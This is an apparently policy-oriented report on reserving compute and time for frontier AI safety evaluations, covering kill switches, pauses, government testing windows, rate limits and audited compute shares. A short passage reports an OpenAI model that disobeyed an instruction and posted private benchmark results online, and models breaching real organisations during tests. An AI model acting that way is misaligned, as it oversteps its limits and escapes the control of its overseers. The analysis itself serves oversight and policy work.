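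A rule that always makes training wait also has drawbacks, because it delays every run, including those that turn out to be safe, and protects only against problems the tests can find. OpenAI found new failures in its long-running model during limited internal use, and it takes this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from experience. Stopping the run would have delayed that discovery unless OpenAI had used the time to invent better tests.

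In late 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said that the company's pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That disadvantage gives a developer a reason to continue training while tests run, but also a reason to judge its own containment too generously, so the conditions for continuing are worth setting before the run starts.

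### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

The choice between waiting and continuing depends partly on how quickly a developer can stop a run. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off research jobs from its models. Each job has an ID, and the inference engine checks with Control Room whether that job may have more output. After an instruction to stop, the engine can take up to 35 seconds to cut the job off, because it stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

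This is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system decides to stop the job. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the whole process would take just over an hour, with Control Room accounting for about 1% of it. Automatic stopping could remove much of the remaining delay, but false alarms would cause more interruptions.

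Control Room also may not free a job's GPUs, even though it cuts off access to the model quickly. CIOL notes that the underlying process may continue after it loses access. An RL trainer, for instance, might hold its GPUs while it waits for answers that never arrive. To give the machines to an evaluation, the scheduler still has to save the trainer's state, end the process and start the new job.

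A developer could link the two systems so that the scheduler automatically reclaims machines from a stopped job. This would help in an emergency, when testers want to examine a suspicious model immediately. It would not guarantee time for routine evaluations, because Control Room doesn't reserve machines for a future date or restart the interrupted run.

It also creates a new risk for the evaluation itself. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the inference engines reject all research requests, so a fault in that one service can halt training and testing together.

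Safety evaluations are also especially likely to set off alarms, because testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Discarding the stopped attempts would bias the results, just as discarding preempted ones does, so testers should count each stopped attempt as evidence and have someone examine it. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many false alarms have stopped jobs, so outsiders cannot estimate how much extra time an evaluation would need.

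### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also stopped some work in the summer of 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. In July, it had disclosed that its models breached real organisations during misconfigured tests, so safety evaluation was itself part of the hazard, as at OpenAI.

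The RL pause appears to have been narrower than OpenAI's. RL training usually draws on many environments, so a developer can often remove the riskiest and continue the run with the others. This keeps the GPUs busy, but the model misses some of its planned training, and tests of the affected skills may need to wait until the developer restores the environments.

InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's later decision to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks was independent of any security incident. A delay announced before a run starts is much easier to schedule around than a sudden stop like OpenAI's on 20 September. The developer avoids having to restart an interrupted run and can assign the machines to evaluations or smaller experiments for a known period.

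No rule shared by all developers led to either company's pauses. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026.

### Outside assessors and capability thresholds

In November, OpenAI gave outsiders a larger part in checking models during training by signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date and can sample the run's checkpoints. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo and Transluce the compute they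 need for independent testing. The quoted terms don't state a number of GPU-hours, so they don't yet reserve a specific amount of compute.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them much weaker than Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. The assessors have no access to Slack, can speak only to certain staff, and will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide unfavourable information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that California had already sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

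Altman and Brockman then proposed common standards under which companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining and often forecast it, so they could reserve machines for a safety evaluation well before the model reached the threshold.

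However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. RL can produce such improvements with little change in perplexity. A window tied to perplexity alone could therefore fail to open during RL, the stage at which OpenAI stopped training in both August and September.

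## Testing periods set by governments in the EU, US and UK

OpenAI decides how long its invited assessors can test and how much compute they get. Governments have tried to set the length of testing in advance. An EU code of practice suggests at least 20 business days, and the US government asks for up to 30 days' access before release. The UK relies on voluntary cooperation.

### What developers owe testers under the EU code

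The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

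Signatories must give their evaluation teams the following resources:

| Resource | What the Code asks for |
|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests |
| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Model access | Where appropriate, the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | Where appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results |
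| Staff and engineering | Enough people, and help in finding bugs or refusals that lower the scores |

Developers must normally appoint independent outside evaluators in addition to doing their own tests, and must give them the same resources. A developer can skip outside testing only if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that follows this example and then allows 20 business days for testing needs to start the search about eight weeks before release.

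The Code's final text gives the 20-day testing period only as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. The duty is to allow enough time, which could be less than 20 days for a familiar automated test and more for a new one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point calls the 20 days a requirement, which is stronger than the Code's wording.

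The ten-day GPU reservation from the earlier example would fit within twenty business days, or four weeks. Testers could spend the first week preparing on a few GPUs, run the main tests for ten days, and use the remaining 11 days for analysis and repeat tests. The developer would need to keep some GPUs available after the main reservation ended, since testers often find a bug only when they examine the results.

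The Code doesn't specify an amount of compute, but it requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities as well as relevant attackers could, so testers can argue for large token budgets. If a criminal group could use 50 million tokens per attempt, a developer would struggle to justify limiting its tests to two million.

Signatories also may not undermine outside evaluators' tests by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This rule could conflict with OpenAI's monitoring of evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. Evaluators and developers would have to agree on the monitoring before the testing period begins, or they could spend part of that period negotiating.

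### Before sale, not before internal use

These resource duties apply to the full risk assessment that signatories must complete at least before placing a model on the EU market. Earlier in development, they need only run lighter tests at points they choose themselves, and these tests don't have to meet the same standards. A developer could therefore use a model internally after only light tests, as long as the results didn't trigger a full assessment.

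METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might choose those points. Its imaginary developer runs light tests whenever effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model to new teams, adding tools or using it for significant internal operations. If effective compute grows steadily during a 40-day run and the first test is on day 4, the next are on days 8, 16 and 32. The gaps between tests grow as the model becomes more capable, so the developer may also want tests at fixed intervals late in the run. The dates are easy to forecast, and the scheduler could reserve a small group of machines for each test.

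### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers enforce the Act rather than the Code. A company that has not signed the Code can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Giving testers ten business days instead of 20 would not automatically break the law. The Commission would have to argue that the resulting evaluation was inadequate, which would be easier if the testers had reported running out of time or compute.

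It would also need staff who can judge whether a test was long enough. In July 2025, the chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They cited the UK's AISI as an example of how a government can recruit such specialists.

### The American request for 30 days

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to powerful models. The law firm Taft summarises the order in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Nothing in the order may be read as creating mandatory licensing or approval.

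Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. If they receive it two weeks before the public does, a full 30-day government period starts 44 days before public release, so a developer that counts back only 30 days would start two weeks late.

The 30 days are a maximum period of access, and the developer doesn't have to wait that long before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Semafor describes a firmer request for laboratories to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should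 allow for the access period.

An earlier draft of the executive order would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government also has other ways to hold back a model, such as the export controls it placed on Claude Fable to delay its deployment, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*.

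The US National Security Agency (NSA) leads work on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The government's cybersecurity agency and its standards institute also help build the benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A model that is dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking would presumably not be covered.

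The administration finalised the framework by early August and kept it confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that companies don't have to disclose whether they took part, although OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted Astra. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the government tested Astra, how much compute the tests used or whose machines ran them.

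Choosing where to run the tests is harder when the benchmark is classified. The developer's staff might see the questions if the tests run on its ordinary servers, but using government machines means the developer has to hand over secret weights and help install them. An isolated part of the developer's data centre might avoid both problems, but the developer would have to reserve GPUs there for up to 30 days, perhaps without knowing how many the government will use.

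The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate federal body, also tests models under voluntary agreements. It reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and already had them with OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that CAISI concentrates on national security risks, including biology and hacking. She questions its independence because it describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government. The agreements widen the range of tests, but developers can still decide how much access to give.

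### British compute and secret weights

AISI has no testing law to enforce, so it too depends on developers' consent. It does have a claim on public compute, because in 2023 the British government promised its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to the AI Research Resource, a national group of supercomputers. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs. At the 500 tokens a second per GPU assumed earlier, it could process 50 billion tokens in about five hours.

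That speed is of little use for testing a secret model, because developers normally keep the weights on their own servers and let testers send requests through an application programming interface (API). The model therefore runs on the developer's GPUs rather than the government's in Bristol. The table shows how the work would usually be divided if the developer keeps the weights.

| Part of the evaluation | Whose machines |
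|---|---|
| Running the secret model | Developer's |
| Fine-tuning it or reading its internal calculations | Developer's |
| Simulated networks and other test environments | AISI's or the developer's |
| Grading answers with an open-weight model | AISI's |
| Testing open-weight models | AISI's |

Public compute can still speed up preparation. AISI could build a cyber test on an open-weight model, fix the bugs and estimate the tokens needed before it gets access to the unreleased model. Priority on a national machine doesn't guarantee time in a particular week, so AISI would have to book compute for its share of the work, as a team inside a company does.

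Developers supply more of the computing for a test when testers get deeper access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which testers see only the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning, from grey-box access, which can include fine-tuning, and white-box access to all the model's internal calculations. They found no case of outside testers using white-box access on a closed model. Secure enclaves, which protect data while a computer processes it, could allow such tests without exposing the weights, but they are not yet efficient enough for large computations. Until they are, a government that wants deep access needs either the weights or guaranteed time on the developer's machines.

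### Days of access through a shared connection

Outside testers have often received much less than the time suggested in the EU code. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to adapt their methods or repeat failed tests.

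The Future of Life Institute asked developers about the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before release. The answers are mostly the companies' own accounts of 2025 models, and other testers may have had less time.

| Company and model | Longest access | Limits on requests | Outside tests finished before broad internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Not stated | No |
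| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Higher than customers' limits | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok-4 | More than 5 weeks | Higher than customers' limits | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | None | Yes |

Charnock and colleagues believe that no frontier company has allowed outside testers more than 20 business days, but xAI reports allowing over five weeks. xAI did not name its testers, so its claim is hard to check.

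In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers' access to models had shrunk in some cases from weeks to days. Testers often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage cap. Larger tests were also becoming too expensive for them.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to access being voluntary. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, so they have little leverage to demand more time or compute. METR also receives compute credits from companies whose models it tests. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes with their own computers and funding. That would reduce dependence on credits, but for closed models the institutes would still need the weights or a guaranteed connection.

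Longer access also requires the developer's staff to spend more time supervising the testers, makes security harder, and may delay the release. The model may change during those four weeks, so testers may have to repeat a small part of the evaluation on the final version, which would require a second, shorter reservation.

### When a rate limit uses up the period

A limit on tokens per minute can make a testing period too short even if the developer keeps its promise about dates. The illustrative tests for one model version use 50 billion tokens. At one million tokens a minute, they take about 35 days, which is too long for a 30-day period. At ten million a minute, they take about three and a half days.

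| Testing period | Tokens available at 1 million a minute | Rate needed for 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 10 billion | 5 million a minute |
| 14 days | 20 billion | 2.5 million a minute |
| 20 business days (28 days) | 40 billion | 1.24 million a minute |
| 30 days | 43 billion | 1.16 million a minute |
| 90 days | 130 billion | 0.39 million a minute |

The table assumes that testers use the full rate day and night from the first minute. If they spend the first ten days of a 30-day period preparing, they need about 1.74 million tokens a minute for the remaining 20 days. Testing all ten versions of the model would take ten times the rate.

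Teams that share a connection slow each other down. If five teams share a limit of ten million tokens a minute and all of them are busy, each gets two million and needs more than 17 days to finish. The way the developer counts tokens also matters. If reread tokens count toward the limit, an agent that rereads 100,000 tokens at every step uses up a one-million-token limit in ten steps.

The rate at which testers can use tokens determines how many GPUs the developer must provide at one time. At 500 tokens a second per GPU, one million tokens a minute takes about 33 GPUs and ten million takes about 333. The tests use 27,800 GPU-hours at either rate if testers complete them, so a lower rate limit reduces the number of GPUs needed at once but not the total compute. If the testing period ends before they finish, the developer uses less compute only because the testers did less work.

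A useful guarantee would therefore give each tester a minimum rate and a number of days, and would extend the period if the connection failed. A two-day failure during a week of access removes 29% of the testing time. The EU code's phrase "adequate compute budgets" could support such terms, but testers would have to negotiate the figures.

### Waiting before internal use

The European and American testing periods come before release, which is too late to prevent harm from internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes the long-task model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff. OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model got onto the internet and posted them publicly. AI Futures Notes warns against delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal deployment.

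OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal deployment, and the review ends when the reviewers are satisfied. In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed a fixed wait, which sets a minimum number of days before internal use and lets training continue. Anthropic introduced a narrower wait the same month. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

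Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the law to require a much longer wait. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), he asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using frontier models to train future generations. Researchers would use this time to test safety and improve security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back.

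### The case for letting training continue

Delaying only the internal use of a new model sets a company back much less than pausing training. Pausing a run on 16,000 GPUs for 14 days would lose about 5.4 million GPU-hours. If training continues, the company loses only the benefit its staff would have got from the new model, so it has less reason to shorten the tests.

The wait also comes just before the model gets wider access to the company's code, documents and other systems. Because its length is fixed, outside testers can plan for it and managers cannot end it early to meet a launch date.

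However, the tests need machines that the training run isn't using. Running 300,000 GPU-hours of tests in 14 days takes about 890 GPUs, compared with 1,250 for the ten-day window in the earlier example. If a rule sets a waiting period but reserves no machines, testers could spend most of that period in a queue.

The rule also has to define what starts the waiting period, because the model keeps changing. One solution is to give each checkpoint its own waiting period. Staff could then use the checkpoint from day 20 on day 34, while the run continued with a newer version that they could not yet use. If the period restarted with every change to the model, no version would become available until training ended. A single period that never restarted would let the developer test an early, weak checkpoint and then give its staff a much stronger one.

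How much a longer wait slows development depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two further models on 9 November, 48 days later. If each model had advanced the frontier, and researchers had to wait 60 days after its release before using it to develop successors, the November models would have arrived before the wait for Opus 5.5 ended. With a 14-day wait, researchers could have used Opus 5.5 for 34 days before the November models arrived.

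### Objections to a fixed wait

The main weakness of letting training continue is that a model can cause harm before anyone starts to use it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote on X that a capable, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's September incident supports him because it happened during a training run. A wait before internal use would not have stopped that run, so developers would need a separate rule for pausing dangerous training.

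A fixed number of days also doesn't guarantee a good test. A company could do little testing during the two weeks, or testers could find a warning sign on the last day, too late to investigate it. The rule would work better as a minimum, with internal use starting only when the days have passed and the model has met the safety standard. It would then resemble OpenAI's review, but with protection against a rushed decision.

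*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's 14-day wait. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and it decides which projects qualify. This is a serious gap because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. A study of how to make a model follow instructions reliably might reduce misbehaviour and also make the model better at research. Evaluators with access to internal job records could check what the model worked on, and Amodei's proposed law would provide for independent auditors with employee-like access.

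Other critics consider waiting periods far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build such systems first. A waiting period is a compromise between these positions, and how much it improves safety depends on what the developer does if the tests go badly. Amodei's proposal would let the government block models that fail independent safety testing, a power the June executive order does not provide.

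## Guaranteed shares of compute: OpenAI's 20% pledge and proposals to audit one

Unlike a testing period or a waiting rule, a promised share of compute provides machines but doesn't fix a number of days. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023, and insiders say the company didn't keep it. In 2026, researchers proposed ways to measure such shares, audit them and set them by law.

### What OpenAI promised

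OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on superintelligence alignment, which means ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people act as people intend.

OpenAI pledged the 20% to safety research, not safety evaluation. The team planned to train misaligned models deliberately and check that its methods could detect them, which might have produced better tests. But OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. Pre-release testing presumably belonged to that existing work, so the pledge would not have reserved any compute for it.

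The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the compute. Its opening paragraph links the 20% to the new team, while a later one says OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. In 2024, US senators asked whether the company planned to honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had committed the compute to AI safety over several years, that this had always covered work across the company, and that it still upheld the commitment. "AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment. If it includes routine testing of products, OpenAI could count compute it would have used anyway.

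### Four readings of 20%

The amount is also uncertain. Taken literally, "secured to date" refers to the compute OpenAI had bought or contracted by July 2023. The South China Morning Post instead reported that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the compute secured over the next four years, which would include later purchases. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year.

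A hypothetical example shows how much these readings differ. A company has secured 100,000 GPUs when it makes the promise, and its fleet doubles at the start of years 2, 3 and 4, reaching 800,000.

| Reading | GPUs in year 1 | GPUs in year 4 | Four-year total (GPU-hours) | Share of fleet in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original stock every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 701 million | 2.5% |
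| 5% of the original stock every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 175 million | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 175 million | 2.1% |
| 20% of the fleet as it grows | 20,000 | 160,000 | 2.6 billion | 20% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. Even under the generous version of the literal reading, the reserved share falls from 20% of the fleet to 10% after the fleet doubles once, 5% after two doublings and 2.5% after three. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. A fleet that grew at that rate from the date of OpenAI's pledge would double three times in 27 months, by October 2025. The date is only a rough guide, because one company's fleet can grow at a different rate from worldwide sales.

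### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn, for a May 2024 report in *Fortune*, that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had an allocation in the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months after announcing it.

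Some sources blamed the team's poor access to compute on its loss of influence. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and played no part in the team's work afterwards. Five sources said access then got worse, though another said the problems had existed from the start. In either case, the team depended on someone senior to argue for its compute.

The team got only around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. Older chips are usually slower, so a team's share of GPUs can overstate its share of compute. If 2% of a company's chips run at a third of the speed of the others, they supply only about 0.7% of its computing power.

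These reports don't quite prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise. The four years end in July 2027, and 1% or 2% in the first year is compatible with a plan to provide most of the compute in the last. But OpenAI never published such a plan, and the team that the announcement called its main research bet no longer exists. OpenAI also hasn't published how much compute its safety work receives, so outsiders can't check whether other teams received the rest.

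### What developers disclose and promise in 2026

Anthropic has since published its own estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used an estimated 6% of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work's share of all compute was lower, at roughly 4% if research and development took between 60% and 73% of the total.

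The economist Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. One week is an especially poor guide to evaluation's share of compute. The developer with 24,000 GPUs in the earlier worked example uses 5.2% of them for safety evaluation during each ten-day window and none between windows, so a one-week snapshot could show 5.2% or zero, while the yearly average is about 0.6%.

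Anthropic does not promise to keep safety work at 6%. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan for outside evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company and monitor such figures. That could make the measurement more reliable without committing any compute. Gan also quotes Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, in which the company describes planning its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". To promise safety work a share of its compute, Anthropic would need more detailed accounts.

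No large developer appears to have publicly committed a fixed share of its compute, or a number of GPU-hours, to safety evaluation. OpenAI's promise to give Apollo Research and Transluce the compute they need comes closest, but the published terms contain no figure. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and independent auditors but, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

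### How an audited share would work

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen propose accounts that would let outsiders check how an AI company divides its compute. Their main aim is to verify that companies have slowed capability research, but the accounts could also show whether a company had kept a promise about safety.

The company first logs every workload in a database. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, chip type, time window and user. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. Entries for inference include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. The company also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

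The company then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100. If an old chip has a third of an H100's speed, 300 hours on it count as 100. This would prevent the company from meeting a target with its slowest machines. OpenAI allegedly tried to supply its alignment team with its slowest machines.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads by whether they advance capabilities. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly to include experiments to improve algorithms or data, training more capable models, and running models to support either. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. They concede that a precise definition is difficult and consider it less important than preventing "non-capabilities" compute from producing large gains in capability.

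The company also estimates how much compute is idle, counting machines that are switched off, out of service or not yet in use, as well as hot spares.

It then publishes the totals, for instance every two weeks. One example disclosure looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with output that later feeds into training | 2% |
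| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The disclosure would also explain the method, list unresolved discrepancies, and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random in proportion to their compute. With 30 independent draws, a project that used 10% of the non-capabilities compute would have a 96% chance of appearing, and one that used 1% would have a 26% chance. The sample would therefore mostly expose large projects that the company had miscategorized.

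Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and moving to financial reports or direct regulation. They expect this to encourage internal checks, because chief executives and boards would want to avoid signing something false.

### Where a safety evaluation appears in the accounts

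Dean and Larsen put evaluations under internal inference, along with coding agents used by staff and the attempts a model makes during RL. They divide internal inference into capabilities and safety. A complete safety evaluation would still span several categories. They assign the first and last rows of the table themselves, and the other assignments follow from their definitions.

| Part of the evaluation | Likely category |
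|---|---|
| Running the tested model | Internal inference |
| Fine-tuning it for elicitation | Research and development |
| Monitoring the test | Monitoring |
| Outside testers' requests through an API | External or internal inference |
| Reserved machines waiting for a late checkpoint | Idle |
| Best-effort training jobs on reserved machines | Capabilities research and development |
| Hot spares | Idle |

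To prove it had kept an evaluation promise, a company would therefore need an extra label linking all the jobs in one evaluation. Otherwise, an auditor might see the inference but miss the fine-tuning and monitoring.

Capabilities and safety work are harder to separate with a label. Suppose testers measure whether a model can carry out AI research on its own. The test shows how dangerous the model is, but developers can also use the results to decide which research skills to train next. Under the broad definition, the test could count as capabilities work even though the developer ran it for safety. Two honest companies might therefore report very different safety shares for the same set of tests.

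### How accurate the audit would be

Dean and Larsen consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. A company could leave some compute out of the count or misclassify capability research, and staff could do so without the leadership's knowledge. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat, but no company has yet tried such a scheme.

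An error of that size matters much less for verifying a slowdown than for verifying a safety share. In their illustration, a company that slows down cuts capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, it couldn't hide a drop that large, but it would exceed the 4% that the example company uses for all its non-capabilities research. It would also be about ten times the 0.6% that four full safety evaluations a year would use in the worked example.

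An evaluation's 300,000 GPU-hours would be only 3.7% of what 24,000 GPUs can supply, even in the two weeks when it runs. To confirm that the evaluation took place, an auditor would do better to examine its jobs directly than to rely on the company's total compute use. This should be easier than auditing the whole company, because the evaluation team would want the auditor to find its jobs.

### Minimum shares set by law

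A legal minimum could prevent a company from quietly abandoning its promise. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, suggests the US government could require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research, so it would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from work done with the safety compute. If a company used that compute to advance capabilities, it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits, which might help outside testers who can't afford large evaluations.

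The publication rule could make safety research less useful, because companies would avoid experimenting with the secret code behind their best models. The proposal therefore allows exceptions and starts with a minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities. The minimum would rise to 25% only once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress. The project also recommends pilots at 5% to 20%.

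Safety evaluations would need exceptions more often than other research. Published test questions could enter the training data of later models, and published records of successful cyberattacks could help real attackers. The company could publish the method and overall results while auditors checked the full records. The proposal lets researchers ask auditors for exceptions case by case, but a short evaluation window may not leave enough time for that. A standard exception for safety evaluations, agreed in advance, would be better.

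### Taking compute from customers or from research

A larger share of compute for safety has to come from another use. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Gan's model covers a future "takeoff period" of 18 months, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the reference case, capability research receives 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Total compute doubles every six months.

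A regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, within two limits:

- Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period.
- No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival could otherwise overtake the company.

The speed of capability research depends on the compute it receives and on the model that assists it:

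**Research speed = productivity of the current model × √(research share × total compute)**

This formula does not include the customer share. If safety research rises from 5% to 15% of compute and the customer share falls from 45% to 35%, capability research keeps its 50%, and every new capability arrives on schedule. Customers get slower or scarcer services.

If capability research gives up the ten points instead, its share falls from 50% to 40%. For a given model and amount of total compute, research then runs at √(40 ÷ 50), or about 89%, of its previous speed, and the takeoff period ends about 1.3 months late. The delay is smaller than the drop in speed might suggest because the fleet keeps growing, so the slowed company has more compute when it reaches the later stages. Halving the research share would delay the end by 4.1 months.

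Slower research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives, but it also prolongs people's exposure to models at each level of danger. In Gan's main case the first effect is larger, so a point of compute taken from research reduces the danger by 25% more than a point taken from customers. Taking compute from research can still be the worse choice, because it delays the better services that customers would get from a finished model.

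In the worked example, four full evaluations a year use 0.57% of the compute. The model implies that taking 0.57 percentage points from capability research throughout Gan's takeoff period would delay the end of that period by about two days. But it treats all research compute as interchangeable, so it leaves out the longer delay from postponing an experiment that the next training run needs.

### How the model gets from 75% to 51%

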